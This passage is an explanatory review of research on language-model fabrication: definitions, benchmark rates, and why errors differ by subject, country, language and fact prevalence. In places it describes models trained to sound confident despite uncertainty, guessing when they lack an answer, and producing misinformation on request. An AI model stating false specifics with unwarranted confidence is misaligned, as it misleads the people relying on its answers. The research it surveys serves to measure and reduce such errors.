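# Why language models fabricate more in some subjects than in others

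## What is fabrication, and how can its rate be compared between subjects?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, which many people now ask questions they once took to a search engine or an encyclopedia. The answers are far more reliable on some subjects than on others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama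 gave three different answers, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and every title and year was wrong. These wrong answers have the same form as a correct answer about Einstein.

### What counts as fabrication

A fabrication is a false specific (a name, a date, a citation, a figure) that a model states as fact. Researchers more often say "hallucination", but the meaning of that word has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any claim that the source document does not support, including true ones. It later came to cover claims that are false about the world. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has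 no real address. A summarisation researcher may count that reply as a hallucination because the passage does not support it, but someone testing general knowledge would not, because it is true.

Misreading a supplied document is a different fault from fabricating about an obscure person, because the document contains the right answer. Models that do equally well with supplied documents can also differ widely when they answer from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models both on long answers drawn from a supplied document and on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its own parameters, with no search, documents or tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored 70% and 69% on the documents, but 31% and 76% on the closed-book questions.

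Errors of reasoning are different again, because they can occur even when the question contains all the information needed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably because it processes text in chunks called tokens (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Such steps cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

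Some cases are borderline. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data and is only out of date, but a test that checks answers against current facts will still mark it wrong. For citations, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) separates inventing a reference from naming a real paper and misstating its details. Both give false details, but in the second case a reader can often still find the paper. An earlier audit by the same team found a published article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "factual fabrication" only for claims that nobody can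 check against evidence, so a wrong birthday would usually count there as "factual inconsistency".

Liu and colleagues would also exclude cases where a model "may know it is uncertain" but has learned to sound confident anyway, which they call incentive errors. The definition of fabrication given above includes these cases because it depends only on the output. That is an advantage here, because the dispute is about whether a false date comes from missing knowledge or from a trained habit of answering.

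### How developers train a model

Training has several stages, and each has been blamed for fabrication.

In **pretraining**, developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. It learns facts because they help it predict text. Base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct.

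**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the base model further on example prompts paired with good responses. This teaches it to answer a question instead of, for example, writing more questions. The examples also teach it when to answer and when to decline.

In **reinforcement learning from feedback**, the model produces responses, human raters or another model score them, and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading schemes reward guessing, while *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an opposite pressure to hedge or decline to answer when questions are obscure.

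### Prevalence and the long tail

The prevalence of a fact is how often it appears in a model's training data. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. In web text, a small fraction of facts appear very often and most appear rarely. The rare ones make up the long tail. Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed cut-off for where the tail begins. Their survey covers languages with little written text, cultures with a small presence online, specialised matters such as rare diseases and local statutes, and events too recent or too poorly digitised to have left much trace.

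Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually estimate how common a topic is in it from proxies such as page views or citations. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a page from all the others. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate about concepts that are rarer in pretraining data.

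Facts within a subject vary in prevalence. Medicine includes common facts, such as the symptoms of measles, and rare ones, such as the dosage in an abandoned drug trial. When a model fabricates more about one subject than another, the cause may be a different mix of common and rare facts, or something else.

### The rates, and how they fit together

Suppose a researcher puts a set of questions to a model and grades each response. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 closed-book questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, use four grades: *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct ones, *i* incorrect ones, and *a* abstentions, where the model declines or states that it does not know. Three rates follow from these counts:

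- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Wrong-answer share = i / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The wrong-answer share is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, which is how often a person asking those questions would get a false answer.

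Since (p + i + a) / (c + p + i + a) is just 1 minus accuracy, the denominators cancel and

wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

A model may fabricate more in one subject than in another because it lacks the answer more often, because it is more likely to give an answer when it lacks one, or both.

In this hypothetical example, a model gives no partial answers. Its accuracy is 70% in subject A and 30% in subject B, and its hallucination rate is 50% in both. The last row shows subject B with a hallucination rate of 20% instead.

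| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject A | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 18% |
| Subject B | 30 | 35 | 35 | 50% | 54% |
| Subject B, more abstention | 30 | 14 | 56 | 20% | 32% |

When the model lacks an answer, it is no more likely to make one up in B than in A, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers in B because it lacks the answer more often. If it abstained more often in B, it would give 14 wrong answers per 100 questions there, slightly fewer than in A. But nearly a third of its answers in B would still be wrong (14 out of 44), against 18% in A (15 out of 85). The number of wrong answers per 100 questions matters when counting errors over a whole workload, while the share of answers that are wrong matters when deciding whether to believe a particular reply.

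Jackson and colleagues also report a net score, which is accuracy minus the wrong-answer share, times 100. It is useful for ranking, but it combines the two factors again. Subject B with more abstention scores 16, the same score a subject would get if the model answered every question and got 58% right.

Two models with similar accuracy can have very different hallucination rates. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 short factual questions to a range of models in *SimpleQA Verified*. OpenAI's o4-mini got 23% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 19%. But o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong on about 74% of all the questions, while Claude Opus 4 abstained on almost two-thirds and was wrong on about 16%. Their hallucination rates were therefore roughly 95% and 20%. Both are 2025 models, but on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, the highest accuracy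 (68%) and the lowest hallucination rate (4%) still belong to different models.

This split is a simplification. "Lacking the answer" covers both facts that the model's parameters do not contain (a failure of encoding) and facts that they contain but the model fails to produce (a failure of recall). It also covers questions that the model could have answered correctly but declined. In the last row of the table, the more cautious model withholds only wrong answers, but a real one will probably withhold some correct ones too, which lowers its accuracy. Lucky guesses raise accuracy, and a guess is much more likely to be right on a true-or-false question than on a birthday, which has 365 possible answers. A subject full of true-or-false questions will therefore show higher accuracy than a subject full of dates, even if the model knows equally little about both.

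### Why rates from different studies do not line up

Studies do not share a denominator. Bang and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", but they divide wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. Their published figures allow a conversion:

| Model | Wrong / answers given (Bang and colleagues) | Wrong / all not correct | Wrong / all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
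| GPT-4o | 45% | 91% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27% | 17% | 12% |

GPT-4o looks more reliable than Claude 3 Sonnet by the measure in the first column but much less reliable by the other two, even though all three measures are based on the same responses.

The measured rate also depends on whether models are allowed to abstain. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. If a study requires an answer to every question, the hallucination rate will be 100%, partial answers aside, because every question the model does not get right counts as a wrong answer. Graders also differ in strictness. For a SimpleQA Verified question about the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282 and a model answered 8,333. That was incorrect under the older grading instructions, but Haas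 and colleagues accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which makes it correct. Such a change will raise scores more in a subject whose answers are mostly figures than in one whose answers are mostly names.

Search also affects the rate. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results with tools on the same questions where the best model scored 55% without them. A rate measured on a chatbot with web access reflects the search engine and how the model reads its results at least as much as what the model has stored.

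Question difficulty is the hardest of these to deal with, because it remains a problem even within a single study that fixes the model, the prompt and the grading. Benchmark designers want questions that current models fail. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA as a deliberately hard set, and Haas and colleagues made it harder when they cleaned it up, by favouring questions that three leading models had all got wrong. Cheng and colleagues kept only closed-book questions that none of five open-weight models could answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from its benchmark that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed.

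This kind of filtering can hide differences between subjects. Suppose a model answers 90% of history questions and 50% of law questions correctly, and the benchmark's designer removes every question it got right. The model then scores zero in both subjects, and similar models will score low in both, so the benchmark shows little or none of the 40-point gap that exists in ordinary use.

The choice of questions within a subject can also skew a comparison. In the original SimpleQA, 119 of the 4,326 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so any geography score on it partly measured knowledge of Colombian local history. Small samples make this problem worse. Artificial Analysis has released a tenth of its original question set, about 600 questions across 42 topics, or about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues themselves warn against using that public portion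 to compare domains.

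## In which subjects, countries and languages do models fabricate most?

No ranking of subjects holds across models and tasks, but several comparisons show wide gaps. Models give false citations more often in structural engineering than in AI research, and more often for little-known mental disorders than for depression. They are less accurate on facts about countries in sub-Saharan Africa than about those in North America. Surprisingly, in a study of 30 languages, the amount of text a language has online made no visible difference to the error rate. All these results also depend on which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as an error, so they may not reflect the subject alone.

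### Six professional domains

AA-Omniscience covers more subjects than most benchmarks. Its 42 topics fall into six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues avoided trivia and chose domains that matter economically, which together make up 44% of US wages. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, threw out ambiguous ones and kept those only an expert could answer. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

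When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the model with the best net score varied by subject. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, in software engineering and in humanities and social sciences, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The model with the best overall score was therefore not the best one for medical questions. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth of 36 models overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

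These results rank models only within each domain, because Jackson and colleagues rescaled the scores separately for each one, showing the best model in green and the worst in red. A domain in which every model scored badly will therefore show the same spread of colours as one in which every model scored well. Raw scores would not compare the domains reliably either, because the question-writing system also filtered the questions for difficulty, which can hide differences between subjects. The sources are also mostly from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so a model's score in law may be a poor guide to how accurately it answers questions about the law of Kenya or Peru.

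In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis still rescales the domain scores in the same way. Overall scores have risen a great deal since launch, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, getting 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. The question set is also harder now and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions, half the original number. Most of the rates below come from older or smaller models, so they show differences between subjects better than they show how often the best current models go wrong.

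### Citations in different research fields

Citations look like a fairer test, because the request is the same in every field and a paper either exists or does not. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in four fields and looked up the 69,557 citations in three bibliographic databases. The models, from seven developers, were small or mid-range, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The instructions asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only those they were confident exist.

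| Field | Citations counted as fabricated |
| --- | --- |
| Natural language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

Naser attributes this order to training data. AI research is widely available on the open web, in preprints, conference proceedings and technical blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers. This explanation is plausible, but Naser did not measure how much of each field's literature the models had seen, and four fields are too few to test it. The choice of model mattered slightly more than the field. Rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the model and 0.19 for the field.

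Most of the citations counted as fabricated are probably real papers with some detail wrong. Naser's program scored each citation out of 100 for how closely it matched a database record, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted it as real only if it scored at least 80. The "probable" matches, which scored 65 to 79, make up 58% of the citations counted as fabricated. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check a sample of 75 of them by searching the web, and it identified 71 as real papers. Counting all the probable matches as real would cut the overall fabrication rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. If such near misses are more common in structural engineering than in AI, the gap in invented papers between the two fields is smaller than the table suggests.

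The databases may also favour some fields. Naser included one of the three, Semantic Scholar, partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine, the two fields with the lowest rates. A real engineering paper missing from all three databases would count as fabricated. In the web check, 8 of 75 sampled citations that the program had classed as hallucinated outright turned out to be real. Even if every such error were in structural engineering, correcting them would lower the engineering rate by about 7 points, less than a third of its gap with AI research. This estimate assumes that the same share of all citations scoring below 65 are real and that the topics drew equal numbers of citations. Poor indexing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although a sample of 75 leaves a wide margin of error.

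Naser also worded the open requests in two ways. Half asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic ("seminal"), and half asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025 ("recent"). The fabrication rate was 55.0% for seminal papers and 74.1% for recent ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 points. Naser's explanation is that many documents discuss a foundational paper, whereas a recent one may appear in few documents or postdate the training data. This comparison is in one way better than the one between fields, because both versions covered the same topics.

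Both 55.0% and 74.1% are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, so these two kinds of request can't have produced all the citations. The overall rate probably also includes a further set of prompts, in which Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and asked them to pick the five most relevant. Each model produced 1,515 responses. The open requests account for 606 of them (101 topics, two wordings, three repetitions) and a control condition for 303, which leaves 606 for picking from a list. Citations copied from a list should usually be real, so these responses would lower the overall rate. If so, they also lower the rates for the four fields, and someone who simply asks one of these models for references would get a higher rate of faulty citations in every field than the table shows.

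The control prompt asked the models to explain the same topics but told them not to cite specific papers or authors, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that fabrication is induced by requests for citations and is not intrinsic to the models. But because the models were following an instruction, the result doesn't show how often they would volunteer a citation, real or false, if the prompt hadn't mentioned citations.

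Comparisons within one field avoid some of these difficulties. Naser recounts a 2025 experiment by Linardon and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for citations about mental disorders that differ in how well the public knows them. The model fabricated 6% of citations on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with an imagined or slight flaw in one's appearance. This gap of about 23 points within one medical specialty is as wide as the gap between Naser's best and worst fields. Indexing is a weaker explanation here, since papers on both disorders appear in similar journals. Fame may not be the whole cause, because there are fewer papers on body dysmorphic disorder to cite, so a model asked for a fixed number of references will run out of real ones sooner.

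The pattern is similar in economics. Buchanan and colleagues found in a 2024 study that over 30% of the citations from the older model, GPT-3.5, did not exist, and that reliability fell as prompts became more specialised.

### Law, medicine, research and code

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on how people often use chatbots at work, asking follow-up questions and wanting sources for the answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mainly from existing legal tests and bar exams, the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the medical questions from clinical guidelines. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

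In the first three subjects, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge samples up to five claims from each response, looks for each cited source, and reads its full text where it can. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, the judge instead looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, and one such error makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

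| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

Without search, every model that Fan and colleagues tested did worse in research and medicine than in law, often by 30 points or more. This does not show that the models know less medicine than law. On the research questions, 28% of GPT-5.2 thinking's claims cited a source that did not exist or did not match the details given, and the content of 74% failed the check. Most of the hallucinations were therefore claims that the judge could not find in the cited paper. Some of these may be true and supported by a different paper, in which case they are not fabrications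 in the sense used here.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models do better with the titles of papers than with their contents because titles appear all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the full text. The same reasoning may explain why models do better in law. Textbooks, later judgments and student notes all repeat the holding of a leading case, but few documents repeat the third recommendation in a clinical guideline.

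With web search, the differences between subjects nearly disappear for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates all lie between 29% and 33%. They persist for GPT-5.2 thinking, which improves by more than 20 points in research and medicine but not at all in law. Fan and colleagues point to two causes of the errors that remain in research. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. A subject can therefore look unreliable because the models can't open its sources, regardless of what they have learned about it.

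The programming column needs separate treatment because Fan and colleagues scored it by response rather than by claim. Suppose a legal answer contains five claims, each with an independent one-in-three chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. If Fan and colleagues had scored law the same way as programming, law would look far worse than programming for most models.

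The programming questions allow a better comparison, because the task and the scoring stay the same and only the programming language changes. Python is by far the most widely used of the four languages in the test. GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its responses in Python, 47% in R, 62% in Elixir and 63% in Scala. Python had the lowest rate, or tied for it, for every model except GPT-5.2 thinking, which did marginally better in R. The gap is narrower for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 ranged only from 20% in Python to 30% in R. With about 150 responses per language, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

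Within law, fabrication varies with the level of the court. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Dahl and colleagues, tested earlier chatbots on questions about US federal cases and found frequent hallucinations, defined as answers unfaithful to the "controlling legal landscape" (quoted in *Place Matters*, 2025). These errors were more common for district courts, the lowest level of the federal system, than for the Supreme Court, whose decisions attract far more commentary. Newer models do better on law in general, but Fan and colleagues' questions draw heavily on bar exams and settled legal rules, so the lower rates they found may not carry over to an ordinary district court judgment that few people have written about.

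### Arithmetic and dates

All of these tests use questions that researchers wrote or selected. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, started instead from a million real conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They removed unsuitable dialogues, grouped the rest by topic, and drew 400 English dialogues in proportion to the size of each group. Human annotators labelled all 800 replies, two per dialogue, and found hallucinations in 251 (31.4%).

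Mathematics and number problems tied with dates, times and calendars for the highest fabrication rate, at 60%. AI and machine learning came third, at 42%. None of these subjects is obscure, and arithmetic and calendars are among the most common topics in training data.

One of the errors shows why familiarity did not help. A user wrote that a bat and a ball together cost $1.20 and that the ball costs 20 cents more than the bat, and asked for the price of the bat. The answer is 50 cents, but the model set up the problem with algebra and then solved it incorrectly. This is a reasoning error, like miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and more facts would not have prevented it. Errors on calendar questions are often reasoning errors too, because someone who asks how many days separate two dates has already supplied the dates. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models reason poorly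 about numbers and time.

This is evidence that a high error rate in a subject can have causes other than limited knowledge, but the figures are weak. The dialogues fall into 24 topics, so the average topic has only about 33 replies. Three annotators who labelled the same 200 dialogues agreed only moderately on which replies contained a hallucination. The label also covers more than false statements. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 conflicted with the user's request, for example by describing a substance when the user had asked how to make it. The models are from 2023, before developers began training them to write out long chains of intermediate steps, so the arithmetic error rate is badly out of date.

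### Countries

*WorldBench* (2024) asked models for the same statistics about many countries. According to *Place Matters*, the models' answers were consistently less accurate for countries in sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America. Using the same type of question for every country avoids one of the main objections to comparisons between subjects. Another objection remains, which is that published statistics for poorer countries may vary more between sources, so an answer that matches one source may be marked wrong against another.

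More recent work is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) tested four models with downloadable parameters on AI governance in richer countries (the Global North) and poorer ones (the Global South). Overall fabrication rates ranged from 61% for Mistral Large 3 to 85% for Llama 4 Maverick. The choice of model predicted fabrication better than any other factor in the analysis, including the region, the year and the theme of the question.

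In this paper, the models may even have fabricated less about the Global South, the reverse of the pattern in *WorldBench*. A second measure, VF, was higher for the Global South in all four models (44.5% against 29.7% for Mistral Large 3, for instance). VF seems to be the share of answers that checked out, since the models that fabricated most have the lowest VF, and for each model, 100% minus the overall fabrication rate falls between its two regional VF figures. Such a reversal would not contradict *WorldBench*, because AI policy differs between countries in ways that make some questions easier than others, while a question about population has much the same form everywhere.

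*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, but it measures how often a model produces misinformation when asked to, rather than how often it fabricates on its own. It tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with 440 prompts per country, made by inserting local names into fixed templates. The rates for the United States, Britain and Australia were all close to 66%. Across the world, rates were higher for countries with a lower score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The pattern was the same in the other languages tested, though its strength varied.

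A model that writes a false story on request may have the correct information, so this result concerns willingness rather than ignorance. It still matters here because willingness to answer is one of the two factors behind the wrong-answer share. If models also have less information about poorer countries, and if they are less reluctant to produce falsehoods about those countries in ordinary conversation as well as on request, the two effects would add up. No experiment described here measures both for the same countries and the same model.

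### Languages

The language of a question is separate from the place it concerns, since someone can ask about Nairobi in English or about London in Swahili. If sparse training data causes fabrication, models presumably fabricate more in languages with little text online.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tested this guess on 30 languages and six families of open models. They prepared 51,133 questions that call for long answers, each with a Wikipedia article to check the answer against. Checking that many answers by hand in 30 languages was impractical, so they trained a model to detect hallucinations. They took about 30,000 English passages in which GPT-4 had planted errors, machine-translated them into each language, and used them as training data.

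A detector of this kind makes more mistakes in some languages than in others, so the researchers measured its precision (the share of flagged words that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that it flags) in each language and used these to correct the counts. For example, if a detector flags 100 words with 80% precision and 50% recall, the estimated number of real errors is 100 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 160.

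After this correction, the share of each answer that was hallucinated did not correlate with the size of a language's online presence. Models produced more false words in languages with a lot of text, but only because their answers in those languages were longer. Smaller models hallucinated more than larger ones, and models that support many languages hallucinated more than models that support few.

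This is the strongest evidence here against a simple link between scarce text and fabrication, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that the detector was tested on human-labelled errors in only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), all of which have plenty of text online. It scored 59 to 73 out of 100 on those errors using the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, and 70 to 90 on errors that GPT-4 had planted. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that both kinds of test data led to similar estimates in the five languages. For the other 25, including all those with little text, the correction depends entirely on planted errors.

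The second reason is the choice of questions, which are all based on Wikipedia articles. If the articles in small languages tend to cover capitals, famous people and major events, then questions based on them will be easier than questions based on the far larger English or German editions. A model could be worse at a language and still show the same error rate because its questions were easier. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask the same questions in every language.

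### What these comparisons mix together

When one subject shows more fabrication than another, the questions usually differ in more than their subject.

Difficulty is the most obvious confound, and Fan and colleagues partly controlled for it in a second, smaller experiment. They wrote 350 short questions in arts, geography, history, research and science, all about things that are either very obscure, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery, or made up, such as the height of a mountain that does not exist. They saw no clear difference between subjects in how often models hallucinated. The experiment had only 50 questions in each category, so it could have missed modest differences. But it suggests that much of the apparent difference between subjects is a difference in how obscure the questions are. The results for mental disorders and programming languages fit this, since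 in both cases the subject stays broadly the same and models fabricate less often about the better-known item.

Models also make more errors on some types of question than on others. *FactNet* (2026), a large collection of facts drawn from many languages, includes a test with equal numbers of facts about dates, relations between things, quantities and locations. On the English facts, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 12.8% of the questions about locations and made the most errors on dates and relations. It declined to answer only 2% to 4% of the time, so when it did not know an answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one. History questions often involve dates and geography questions often involve locations, so this difference alone could make models look worse at history than at geography.

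Some subjects also require more exact identifiers, such as section numbers, version numbers, case citations and the codes that identify journal articles. In AA-Omniscience, the grader accepts a figure that is correct to the reference answer's precision, but an identifier must match exactly. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, the model must name the version of NumPy, a Python library, in which a certain feature first appeared. The reference answer is 1.5.0, and the grader marks "1.5" incorrect. Such questions are common in software engineering and law, where practitioners need to know details such as the version or section.

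Identifiers with several parts raise the error rate further. Fan and colleagues' judge rejects a legal citation if the case name, volume, reporter, page or year is wrong. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each of these five details right, independently of the others, it will get the whole citation right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Its error rate would be 5% when asked for one detail and 23% when asked for the full citation, although its accuracy on each detail is the same in both cases.

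## How closely does fabrication follow how often a fact appears in training data?

Models make far fewer errors when asked to link two particular things, such as a paper and its authors, if the link is common in their training text. This relation is strong when researchers compare famous items with obscure ones, but much harder to see among the obscure items, which account for most facts, partly because the usual measures of prevalence stop working there. On some tasks the relation nearly disappears. Models invent medical codes for common concepts almost as often as for rare ones, and they confuse two scientists with each other even when they can answer direct questions about both.

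### Counting the documents behind a question

Researchers can directly measure how often a fact appears in training data only if that data is public. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used two model families that meet this condition, GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (up to 176 billion). For each trivia question, they estimated how many training documents a model could have learned the answer from. They used a program to link each mention of a person, place or other entity in the text to a database entry. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

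Such a count is rough, because a document can name Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The researchers also discarded every question with a count of zero, assuming that the program had missed a mention, so the results exclude facts that were truly absent from the training data.

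Accuracy still rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The prompts showed the models four answered questions and no way to decline, so when the models didn't answer correctly, they presumably nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Two comparisons suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. Human annotators given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when the researchers gave them the paragraph containing the answer.

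To test whether relevant documents improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but the drop on the well-documented questions was large.

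The experiment shows that models learn these answers from the documents counted. Because the researchers always removed all the documents for a question, it does not show how accuracy depends on the number of documents.

Larger models did better, and Kandpal and colleagues used this trend to estimate how large a model must be to handle rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. The estimate is uncertain because the extrapolation is so long. It also changes with the model family and the set of questions, and elsewhere the paper gives 10¹⁵ as an example.

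### Page views, and what newer models have changed

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure of popularity that is much easier to obtain, the monthly views of a Wikipedia page. They took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and turned them into PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation, such as who directed a film. Across ten models, the correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of page views ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3.

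Increasing model size helped mainly with popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the larger GPT-3 got 19%. This is less encouraging than the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rose slowly but steadily as models grew.

Accuracy rose with popularity for questions about directors, but not for questions about countries, where it was high regardless of popularity. A model can often guess the country correctly from the name of a person or place, even if that person or place rarely appeared in its training data.

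Newer models have exceeded both forecasts. Gemini 4 Carbon answers roughly 59% of AA-Omniscience's expert questions correctly, although no current model is close to 10¹⁸ parameters. The extrapolation held the training data and methods of one model family fixed, and developers have since changed both. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models encode 95% to 98% of the tested facts but still often fail to recall the less popular ones.

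Improvements still tend to be larger for well-known facts. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) introduces a training method that raised accuracy on PopQA by an average of 12 points in the most popular quarter of questions, but by only 5 to 8 points in each of the other three.

Partly for this reason, a model whose accuracy correlates more strongly with popularity is not necessarily worse. A model that gets almost everything wrong shows hardly any correlation, because its accuracy is low for popular and obscure facts alike. The correlation strengthens as the model learns the popular facts, and it should weaken again once it has learned most of the others.

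### Naming the authors of 9,108 papers

The most detailed recent test, *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026), gave three models the title and year of a scientific paper and asked who wrote it. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of them the newest from its developer. The study used each paper's citation count as a proxy for how often it appeared in training data.

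They took a random sample of 10 million records from an academic database and filtered it to 1.92 million English-language journal and conference papers. Most of these papers had few citations (the median was 7), so a random sample would have contained almost no highly cited ones. They therefore divided the papers into eight fields and 13 citation bins, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096, and drew up to 100 papers from each combination. Some fields had fewer than 100 papers in the highest bins, so the final sample had 9,108 papers.

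A paper has 3.7 authors on average in this sample, so the researchers did not simply mark each list right or wrong. They counted the matches *M* (names on both the true list and the model's), the false names *H* (only on the model's list) and the missing names *U* (only on the true list). A name matched if the surname and first initial agreed. The score for a paper is

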